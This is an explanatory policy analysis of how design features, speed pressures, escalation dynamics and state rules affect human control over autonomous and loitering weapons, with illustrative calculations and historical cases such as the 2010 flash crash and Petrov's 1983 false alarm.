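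Designers can reduce an operator's workload by requiring attention only when it is needed. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching. An operator could then keep several munitions in transit and arm them one at a time.

### A hold before the dive

A munition that can break off its attack and circle again gives its operator more time and uses little of its endurance. The Mini Harpy flies at up to 200 knots, or about 103 metres per second. At that speed, if the operator first sees the target clearly when the munition is 2 km away, she has 19 seconds before impact. Another circle with a radius of 1 km is 6.3 km long and adds 61 seconds, less than 2% of the one-hour endurance given in the brochure.

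The delay in the link shortens that time. Boulanin and colleagues put the interval between a user's decision and its execution at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. A five-second delay would leave the operator 14 seconds instead of 19, or 75 seconds with the extra circle. A one-minute delay would make a veto impossible during the first approach and leave only about 20 seconds with the circle.

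The extra minute is useful if it brings new information. A munition with a camera can film the target from another side and may show a bus that was hidden behind a wall. One that senses only radar signals would pick up the same signal again, so the extra time would help as little as it did in Holbrook's experiment.

An attacker who holds a strike may lose the target. A missile launcher may drive off, a radar may shut down, or the crew of either may notice the munition and shoot at it. Waiting is therefore easier to justify when the target is a building than when it is a launcher about to fire.

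The operator also has to know what ends the hold. To avoid a repeat of the unintended Patriot launch in April 2003, the hold should end only on a separate order to attack, which no one could confuse with an order to prepare.

The NATO pilot who steered his weapon away from a church in 1999 showed that late intervention can work in combat. But he was already guiding the weapon, so he could intervene more easily than an operator who has to notice a problem with one that has been flying on its own for hours.

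### Displays and earlier warning

A good display shortens the time an operator needs to make a decision. Boulanin and colleagues collect recommendations from research on robots, such as showing the likely accuracy of each piece of information and using colour so that operators can grasp it quickly. They also distinguish between an operator who sees the target and its surroundings, directly or on video, and one who sees an abstract symbol on a radar screen. The Patriot crews in 2003 were shown symbols that were wrong.

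The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires interfaces to show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interfaces must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These sensible requirements could prevent mistakes like the confusion over the Patriot launchers.

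Showing the machine's reasons is less certain to help, since it did not make people more accurate in Patton's radar experiment. For a strike decision, it is probably better to show the evidence, such as the latest image and its age, than a written explanation of the software's choice. The age matters because an operator cannot tell from a sharp picture of an empty yard whether it was taken ten seconds or two hours ago.

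Better sensors give people more time. If Mini Harpy's operator could identify the target from 4 km instead of 2, she would have 39 seconds instead of 19. The gain can be much larger for a ship facing a low-flying missile. A radar on an aircraft 1,000 m up could detect the missile at about 139 km instead of 28 km, by the radar-horizon formula given earlier.

| Radar height | Distance at detection | Warning at 300 m/s | Warning at 900 m/s |
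|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 28 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| 1,000 m | 139 km | 465 s | 155 s |

That is enough time for an officer to consider a single missile, even a fast one. But the navy has to keep an aircraft in the air around the clock, and the warning time shrinks if the enemy launches from closer in. If 20 of the faster missiles arrive together, the officer again has less than eight seconds for each.

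### A short activation window

A limit on how long the weapon stays active keeps the original judgement fresh. How much difference this makes depends on how often civilians come into the area. Suppose that they arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The chance that at least one group has arrived since the last check is:

Chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

At a rate of 0.1 per hour, or one arrival every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one arrival is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, in half an hour and 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%, in six hours. The figures are illustrative, and the second rate in the table is for a somewhat busier place.

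| Time since the last check | 0.1 arrivals per hour | 1 arrival per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 39% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 63% |
| 6 hours | 45% | Over 99% |
| 9 hours | 59% | Over 99% |

Therefore, no single window is short enough everywhere. A commander who accepts a 5% chance can leave the weapon active for about 31 minutes in the quieter place but only three minutes in the busier one. On a city street, the window would shrink to seconds, and a time limit alone would be useless.

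The model leaves out a lot, including that people flee in groups, go to market in the morning and come home at night, so arrivals bunch together. An arrival also does not always mean a death, because the weapon may find no target or the people may leave again. But the model shows why Harpy's nine hours are a problem even if its seeker works perfectly.

Self-deactivation enforces the window by making the weapon disarm, return or destroy itself when the time is up, whether or not anyone is in contact with it. This makes the mission harder to accomplish. If an enemy radar stays silent for 31 minutes, a munition with a half-hour window achieves nothing. Covering six hours takes twelve such munitions unless someone can renew the approval of one already in the air.

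Controls on the environment reduce the arrival rate, the other term in the formula. If patrol boats enforce an exclusion zone at sea and cut arrivals from 0.1 to 0.01 per hour, the chance of at least one arrival in six hours falls from 45% to 6%. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even with such controls, the user still has a duty to judge the attack. Someone who sends a Harpy deep into enemy territory can hardly impose them.

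### A small box

A geographic box limits where the weapon may search. If people approach from all directions, the number who enter a square box is roughly proportional to its perimeter, so halving each side halves the rate of arrivals. In the example, the chance of an arrival over six hours falls from 45% to 26%, the same as for the full-sized box over three hours. A smaller box is also easier to watch.

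The British missile Brimstone is the best-documented example. Before launch, the crew enters the target's position and the distances at which the missile is to start searching, stop searching and destroy itself (Mulholland, 2006, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*). A radar seeker looks for armoured vehicles between the start and stop points, an area CSIS calls a "kill box". In this mode, Brimstone appears to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because its sensors determine which vehicle it hits.

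Brimstone is also much faster than Harpy, which is an advantage because civilians have less time to enter the area before impact. If it flew 20 km at 400 metres per second, an illustrative supersonic speed, the crew's judgement would be 50 seconds old at impact. At 0.1 arrivals per hour, the chance that civilians had entered the area in that time would be about 0.1%. But nobody could have called the missile back, since Mulholland lists a data link only among future improvements. Unless the makers also added a link, slowing Brimstone down would make the crew's judgement older without letting anyone use the extra time.

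Confining Harpy to a box a few kilometres wide requires good intelligence about where the radars are. It would also take away most of Harpy's main selling point, which is that it can search for radars whose position nobody knows.

Brimstone's record also shows that armed forces choose the more controlled option when they have a faster one too. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* notes that designers first made the missile a fire-and-forget weapon against massed armour and later added laser guidance, which lets a person mark a particular target. In *Brimstone* (2018), the manufacturer, MBDA, advertises the "operator-in-the-loop" capability as a way to meet restrictive rules of engagement.

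In combat over Afghanistan and Libya, the Royal Air Force at first fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) describes the first exception, in September 2011. Tornado jets fired a salvo of about two dozen missiles at a large concentration of armoured vehicles that NATO had located near Sebha. Each missile used its own radar to guide itself to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire.

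This is evidence that an air force will accept a slower method when civilians may be close to the target. It is much weaker evidence that the box protects them. The news story does not mention civilians near the vehicles, and damage assessment was still under way. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles in trials in 2005, but that figure measures accuracy, not what a missile does at the edge of its box.

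### A cap on strikes

A cap on how often a weapon can strike limits the harm it can do before somebody notices a mistake. Suppose a weapon with a large magazine strikes every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to realise that it is hitting the wrong kind of vehicle. By then it has struck about six. If its software allowed only one strike every two minutes, she could stop it after the first. Such a cap is the most direct protection against the runaway attack on buses that the ICRC's president described in 2021.

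Each Harpy or Brimstone can strike only once, because the strike destroys it. The commander therefore limits the number of strikes by deciding how many to launch, and a Brimstone crew can choose anything from one missile to twelve. Guns, reusable drones and large swarms need a deliberate rule to limit their strikes.

States have already written a limit of this kind into law. The ICRC points to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small explosives, called submunitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The convention therefore combines a cap on the number of submunitions with two other designs in this catalogue.

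A limit on strikes per hour makes little sense for missile defence, because an enemy who knew that a ship's gun could engage only three targets an hour would fire more than three missiles in that time.

### What the weapon does when nobody answers

A designer has to decide what the weapon does if the link fails or the operator does not reply. It can continue, return, keep circling unarmed, fly to a safe place or destroy itself. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destruction and returning to a specific area as possible fail-safe functions, which the user can set before launch.

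A US Air Force test in December 2020 gives limited evidence that such a fallback can work. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that an F-16 released two experimental bombs that exchanged information and chose targets under rules a planner had loaded in advance. The bombs identified the two highest-priority targets, but a faulty software load kept the commands from reaching their navigation systems, and both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location instead.

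The fault was unplanned, which makes the result more convincing than a staged demonstration. But the test was one flight with two bombs, and the failure was inside the weapon rather than in a link to an operator. The fallback was still an impact, so planners have to choose a place that will be empty when the bomb arrives. AFRL fixed the software for the next test, in which it says four bombs struck their assigned targets, so the fallback was not needed.

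An enemy can also cut the link by jamming, as both sides do in Ukraine, so a munition that destroyed itself as soon as it lost contact would be easy to defeat. For a weapon that has not yet found its target, a good compromise is to disarm and keep flying until a person arms it again. This uses up flight time, and the munition is lost if the link never comes back.

### Renewing approval on a long flight

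Loitering gives a person time to review a strike, but every hour in the air makes the judgement behind the launch less reliable. On a long flight, someone should therefore look at the area again at set intervals and either extend the mission or end it. The weapon should disarm if it receives no extension.

In the quiet area, civilians arrive at a rate of 0.1 per hour and the flight lasts six hours. If an operator checks the area every half hour and cancels the attack whenever she sees civilians, the chance that some have arrived since her last look never exceeds about 5%. Without the checks, the chance that some have arrived rises to 45% by the end of the flight.

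Checks can miss people. Suppose one group in five goes indoors, where her camera cannot see them, and stays there. By the end of the flight, the expected number of groups she has missed is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, and the expected number that have arrived since the last check is 0.05. The chance that at least one group is there is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%. More frequent checks would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from people she cannot see. She would need another source of information, such as a reconnaissance drone that had watched them go in.

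The American directive contains a version of renewed approval. It calls for testing and procedures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator before it continues. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst who annotated the text, notes that the earlier version limited the time but not the area.

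The directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search needs no renewed approval during that time. The directive may also change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending in July 2026.

A Swedish test in early 2026 used a much shorter flight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the targets it found, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, all in under 320 seconds. The drone needed no communication. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that it relied on a map people had drawn.

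At 0.1 arrivals per hour, the chance of an arrival in 320 seconds is just under 1%. The test shows that a drone can find and strike a target in a short window, within limits that people set. A pilot stood by but did not have to step in, so the test is no evidence that a pilot would have noticed a wrong choice in time.

### Which designs would satisfy the ICRC?

A loitering munition could meet most of the ICRC's demands by combining these features. It would fly unarmed to a small area. An operator would look at the area and arm the munition for half an hour, then either approve the dive or order it to circle again. If the munition lost contact with the operator, it would disarm. If its mission ended without a strike, it would destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup in case that failed.

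If the operator could only veto dives instead of approving each one, the munition would count as an autonomous weapon and the ICRC's other limits would apply. Its targets would have to be military by nature, and forces could use it only where there were no civilians. Engineers cannot build the second condition into the weapon, because it depends on where a commander sends it.

Harop, as IAI describes it, comes close to the supervision the ICRC asks for. Harpy fits the ICRC's limits on types of target well but doesn't let an operator intervene, so it would need the ICRC's fallback of self-destruction as well as limits on time and area. IAI's brochure mentions none of these, although Harpy may have some of them.

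The drawbacks of the combined design are greatest in the mission Harpy was built for, destroying enemy air defences. Jamming is likely to be heaviest there, and an attacker who destroys the defences quickly may save several aircrews. A commander might reasonably accept a veto that sometimes fails when the target is a radar in the desert, but that choice is much harder to defend for a munition with a camera and a target list that includes supply depots.

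### Weapons that cannot wait for each shot

Some weapons have to act before any person could judge the individual shot, and none of these designs changes that. Examples include ship guns that engage a missile in its last few kilometres and land-based guns that shoot down mortar shells. Active protection systems, which are launchers on armoured vehicles that destroy an incoming rocket just before it hits, leave even less time. A rocket fired at 300 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second, about half the time that people in the shooting experiments needed to respond to a picture.

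When an enemy fires a rocket from 100 metres away, better sensors cannot give people enough time to decide. The defender cannot abort and try again because the rocket's flight time sets the deadline, and holding fire would let it hit. Large salvos can also leave too little time, even with good warning, as the calculation with 20 missiles shows. A salvo of two dozen Brimstones is different because the air force chose to fire them together and could have fired them one at a time.

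Some missiles arrive too fast for people to supervise the defence against them well, so Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter controls on the environment and the weapon's parameters to compensate. On an armoured vehicle, that could mean restricting the target profile to small objects flying fast towards the vehicle and requiring soldiers on foot to keep their distance. The crew still decides when to switch the system on. In a crowded street, where fragments from an interception could hit passers-by, they may have minutes to make that decision. They need a switch that works at once and a light that shows which mode the system is in.

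## The military case for speed, and the race it creates

Some weapons have to fire before a person can judge the shot, but armed forces also want speed when it isn't physically necessary. A force that finds and strikes targets faster than its enemy can win battles and save its own soldiers, so slowing down puts it at a military disadvantage. But if both sides speed up, much of the advantage cancels out, and both have less time to correct mistakes.

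### The argument for speed

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. A pilot who completes the cycle faster can change the situation before the opponent has responded to the last change. The opponent then acts on outdated information and falls further behind. If one headquarters needs 10 minutes for a cycle and its enemy needs 30, the faster side can act three times by the time the slower one acts on what it first saw.

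A mobile rocket launcher may stop for a few minutes, fire and drive away. If it escapes, its next rockets may hit soldiers or a town, so a slow decision can also get people killed. In a mass attack, a crew that tries to judge every incoming missile or drone may not survive.

Rivals' choices add to the pressure to act faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears an arms race in speed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled Robert Work, the former US deputy defense secretary, asking how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster.

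### What "speed wins" means

The most explicit official statement of the case for speed is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense. In the 9 January memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what people intend.

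Most of the memo is about how quickly the department adopts software, not how quickly its weapons fire. Hegseth wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. But one of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also orders that "operational cycle-time" be measured for all seven. The memo does not mention human control over the use of force.

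Fast adoption can weaken human judgement even if nobody shortens the time for a decision. A crew that trained on one model may soon work with another whose mistakes it does not know. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem even though their system had been in service for years. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The US directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, so the board could perhaps waive some of its testing requirements, but not the law of armed conflict.

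The department began to act on the strategy quickly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team, partly from the private sector, whose main task is to speed up AI development. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks. Seven weeks after the memo, American forces used Maven to help select targets in Iran. Maven is much older than the memo, so that campaign is poor evidence of the strategy's effects.

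Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for fighting in which AI plays a central part, and China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as on the horizon. Some Chinese scholars predict a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to control. Although this is a forecast and not an order to remove people from decisions, it can worry American planners, just as "speed wins" can worry Chinese planners.

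Britain has a narrower aim. In 2025 its government announced a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. An aircraft or drone might then attack a threat that a ship or satellite has detected. Such a network saves time mainly by passing information on faster, which does not determine how long an officer has to approve the strike.

### Which stage needs to be faster?

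A strike has several stages, and a faster machine saves time only at the stage it speeds up. Scharre says the US Army wants to give its artillery useful coordinates within minutes of receiving a satellite image of a target, rather than hours. The invented figures below show what happens to the human decision when software shortens the work before it. In this example, the target is a launcher that will leave after 20 minutes.

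| Stage | Before | Faster software | Faster software and a 20-second approval | Faster software and approval during flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | 120 min | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Plan | 40 min | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Approve | 10 min | 10 min | 20 s | 10 min, while the weapon flies |
| Fly to the target | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 180 min | 28 min | About 18 min | 18 min |

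At first, approval takes up only 6% of the total time, and hurrying the officer would make almost no difference. Once software has shortened the other stages, approval takes up 36%, and the launcher escapes because of it. This is the best reason to expect pressure on human judgement to grow, since the person looks more like the cause of the delay each time another stage gets faster.

In the last column, the attacker launches first and the officer decides during the flight. This saves as much time as a hurried approval and keeps the full ten minutes for judgement. It works only with a weapon that waits for a final order or can abort safely, as some loitering munitions can. Jamming may also cut the officer's link to the weapon.

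When the target is a building, as at Minab, the attacker rarely needs to save those minutes at all.

Physical limits also restrict how fast a war can go. Scharre points out that AI does not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. He expects an exchange of missiles to take hours and even a rapid ground invasion to take days. Cyberattacks, however, can disable networks within seconds.

Senior officers have made similar distinctions. Slides by Scharre (2018) quote General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, as saying that speed is "of the essence" when machines interact in space and cyberspace. But Selva thought it unreasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. General Robin Rand, who headed the US Air Force's nuclear and bomber command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" for a new bomber that would carry nuclear weapons. Stewart, the ICRC's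 military adviser, argues more broadly for slowness, defending tactical patience.

### What fast mistakes cost

Whether to wait before a strike depends on how much harm the delay would prevent and how much it would allow. Suppose ten more minutes of checking would cut the chance of striking the wrong people from 5% to 2%, and such a mistake would kill ten people. Waiting would then prevent 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 deaths on average. If the launcher being targeted kills one person every 50 minutes, it would kill an average of 0.2 people during the delay, so waiting is better. If it kills one person every 20 minutes, it would kill an average of 0.5, so waiting is worse.

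This is a rough guide, because the law does not let a commander simply trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. It also assumes the extra check would find something.

Automation changes how much damage a mistake can do as well as how likely it is. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a thousand copies of a weapon may all make the same mistake, whereas people make different ones. The coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war. He writes that if they had all been firing with nobody able to stop them, the fault that led to the loss of the Tornado could have destroyed many more aircraft.

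The harm before someone stops the weapons is roughly:

Mistaken strikes = number of weapons × mistaken strikes per weapon per minute × minutes until they stop

Scharre's examples from industry suggest how long the last term can be. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, several automatic safety systems reacted within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. If 50 weapons each made one mistaken strike every ten minutes, they would make 40 in eight minutes and 700 in two hours and 20 minutes.

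A reliable off switch could greatly shorten the delay, because a commander does not have to understand a fault before switching the weapons off. But she still has to realise that something is wrong and be willing to switch off her defences during a battle.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows when a rival's speed forces a country to follow. Two rivals each choose to stay slow, with people making the decisions, or to go fast, with machines making them. If only one side goes fast, it gains g and the slow side loses l. Each fast side also causes accidents that lower both sides' scores by d. If both stay slow, each scores 0.

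The table shows one side's score when l is 5 and d is 2. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order affects the choices. The rival faces the same game.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Score | Large gain (g = 4) | Small gain (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | g − d | 2 | −1 |
| Slow | Fast | −l − d | −7 | −7 |
| Fast | Fast | −2d | −4 | −4 |

When the gain is large, each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. If the rival is slow, going fast scores 2 instead of 0, and if the rival is fast, it scores −4 instead of −7. Both therefore go fast and score −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by staying slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay slow does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise unless the other can detect the breach and respond.

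When the gain is small, a side will stay slow if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 0 is better than −1. It will still go fast if it expects its rival to, because being left behind is the worst outcome. Fear alone can therefore start the race, even when neither side wants an advantage.

How much trust does it take? If q is the probability that the rival stays slow, staying slow is the better choice when:

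q > (l − d) / (l − g)

With these numbers, q must exceed (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or 75%. It is hard to be that confident about software that a rival keeps secret. If better defences mean that the slower side loses 3 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 50%. A country can therefore make restraint easier by ensuring that its forces would survive a faster attack, even if it learns nothing new about its rival.

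Finally, if both g and l are smaller than d, staying slow is best whatever the rival does. Scharre makes this argument about nuclear weapons, saying that the United States would have no reason to automate its launch decisions even if another country did, because doing so would still be unwise.

The answer therefore varies with the task. Speed is useful in missile defence even if no rival automates, but it brings little advantage in planned attacks on buildings. For tasks between these extremes, the answer depends largely on how governments judge the damage from accidents. In the game, only damage that a side suffers itself restrains it. This includes friendly fire, and the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the risk of friendly fire at high speed gives armed forces their own reason to keep people involved. Harm to foreign civilians restrains a government only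 if law, politics or conscience leads it to take that harm into account.

### How a mistake could spread

Scharre's fear of accidental escalation starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems. Perrow argued that serious accidents become inevitable over time when a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Two opposing forces of autonomous weapons could form such a system. Neither side can test its software against the other's, because rivals keep their programs secret, and each side has a reason to deceive the other's sensors.

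If two groups of armed, uncrewed boats programmed to return fire met in disputed waters, one boat could mistake a sharp turn for an attack and shoot. If each shot provoked an average of 1.5 shots in reply, and each reply took two seconds, the tenth round of replies would come 20 seconds after the first shot and consist of about 58 shots (1.5¹⁰). With an average of 0.8 replies per shot, the exchange would die out after about five shots in all.

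Real boats would run out of ammunition or sink, but the example shows why the rules for returning fire matter. An officer who needs 20 seconds to understand the first shot would be too late in one case and hardly needed in the other.

Human crews can also overreact, but commanders can give them instructions that are hard to program. Scharre's example is an order to act in self-defense without starting a war. A captain may not know exactly what that requires, but will understand the purpose and may hold fire after a single ambiguous shot.

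There is little evidence on how often such clashes would escalate. In a wargame that the American research organisation RAND published in 2020, set in a future conflict in East Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to doubt that it is likely: armed forces want weapons that work, they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict grows.

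A "flash war", as Scharre called it in Foreign Policy (2018), is more plausible as a short clash than as a whole war without human decisions, because ships and armies take hours or days to move, which gives leaders time to step in. But people would already have died by then, and leaders might not know that a machine had made the first mistake.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash", in which American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. At 2.32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other programs traded faster, the volume rose, which let the investor's program sell faster too.

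The contract fell by 5.1% in just over 13 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A group of programs can therefore worsen a crash even if each one behaves as usual.

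At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the company that owns the exchange, explained the mechanism to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Some investors leave orders to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When the computers calculated that a chain of these orders would move the price too far, they stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still enter, change or cancel most orders during the pause.

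The price then rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in three minutes. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling for minutes. Two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, found in their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

This contrast is good evidence, though not proof, that the pause helped. Duffy had an interest in praising his company's system, and he also mentioned that buyers had begun to return just before the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the five-second pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

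Part of the trouble with individual shares was that no exchange could halt trading on the others. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and Duffy says this made some of the falls worse. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* describes the remedy regulators introduced from June 2010. If a covered share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused on every US exchange.

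A share that reaches its price limit now gets 15 seconds to recover before trading in it pauses for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). A 7% fall in the whole market normally stops all trading for 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they seemed to calm trading without causing harm. But pauses and halts do not remove the causes of sudden falls. Scharre notes that on one day in August 2015, trading pauses took effect more than 1,000 times.

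### Nobody can halt both armies

The pause in Chicago worked because one exchange controlled all trading in the contract. It stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, so nobody lost by waiting. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". If only one country stops firing, it is like the New York Stock Exchange, which could slow its own trading but not trading on other exchanges. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades of 6 May afterwards, but no one can undo a missile strike.

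Still, a country can limit its own part in an accidental clash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes that armed forces build circuit breakers into their own AI systems. Suppose one side in the boat example cuts its average reply to each incoming shot from 1.5 shots to 0.5, while the other still fires 1.5. Over two rounds, each shot then leads to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 shots, so the exchange dies out although only one side has held back. But weaker replies will not stop an enemy that is attacking deliberately, and the restrained side may lose its boats.

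Agreed zones can give people time by keeping machines apart. Two boats heading towards each other, each at 20 metres per second, take 250 seconds to close a gap of 10 km. Officers could use that time to call the boats back or contact the other side. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because each side can see where the other's boats are without inspecting their software.

Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists among the measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid miscalculation. It would include a forum where governments share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. That information could help an officer recognise a malfunction, but armed forces will be reluctant to reveal how their weapons react.

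A hotline is slower. A five-minute call cannot stop a 20-second exchange of fire, but it may prevent the next one if both governments want to avoid a war. A hotline also depends on trust. Scharre points out that Soviet officers could have used the hotline in 1983 to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but an attacker would have denied it.

### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds of a false alarm were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

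Petrov had stronger grounds for caution than even odds of a real attack would have given him. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a system that never misses an attack raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm is then real only about 1% of the time. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also raises an alarm that day, the probability of a real attack rises to about 91%. Checking with the radars was therefore far more useful than looking at the same screen for longer. The calculation fails if one fault can cause false alarms in both systems, as happened with the Patriot radars in 2003.

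AI could leave more time for such checks. If leaders have ten minutes between the first signal and the last moment to respond, software that cuts the analysis from four minutes to one leaves them nine minutes instead of six. Horowitz considers this a serious argument that AI could make nuclear war less likely. Scharre suggests training a system to look for reasons why an alarm might be false, which would give an officer in Petrov's position specific things to check.

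Both also describe a problem with using AI to decide whether an attack is under way. Developers would have to train it on simulations, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, and nobody could test it under real conditions. An officer might still trust the AI more than Petrov trusted the warning from his satellites.

Fast conventional war could again reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes a fear that a country might lose so quickly that its leaders could not make a reasoned decision. Leaders who fear this might plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives, or give local commanders authority to launch in advance. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter for passing on that authority. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would transfer launch authority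 to lower-level commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Leaders who know that some of their weapons would survive a first strike can wait to find out whether a warning is true before they launch. Horowitz therefore expects countries with this confidence to take fewer risks with AI. Submarines that an enemy cannot find may do more to preserve human judgement than any improvement in warning software. But AI might make submarines and mobile launchers easier to track. Horowitz and Scharre both doubt that an attacker could find and destroy nearly all of them at once, though a government that fears this may still shorten its own decision time.

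In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Scharre would like Russia to join them, but he does not know how countries could verify such a promise, because the evidence is in secret software and procedures. The agreement may hold anyway, since neither country has much to gain from letting a machine decide. But it does not guarantee anyone time to think, because a president who approved a launch after two minutes, based on a single AI warning, would still have made the decision.

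## Rules proposed and adopted by states up to November 2026

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and in September 2026 the 128 states in the UN talks agreed that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human judgement and control. Neither standard sets a minimum time for a person to decide. Governments have come closer to limiting how long an autonomous weapon operates and over what area. Such limits help keep a person's judgement from going out of date while the weapon operates, but they do not help when a weapon acts too fast for a person to stop it.

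### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive binds American forces as department policy. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force. The amount of judgement can therefore vary with the weapon and the situation, and people can exercise it before activation. An officer who studies an area, sets limits and switches on a weapon could meet the standard even if the weapon later fires within a second of detecting something.

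Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive very quickly or in very large numbers, are exempt from this extra review, though they must still comply with the law of armed conflict and allow appropriate human judgement. The exemption is reasonable for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. It is more doubtful for defences against a swarm of slow drones, which can also be a saturation attack but are harder to tell apart from harmless objects.

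An unnamed defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with an exemption for weapons that can fire while an operator only watches. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, says that department policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not require a human to be in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible for using the weapon.

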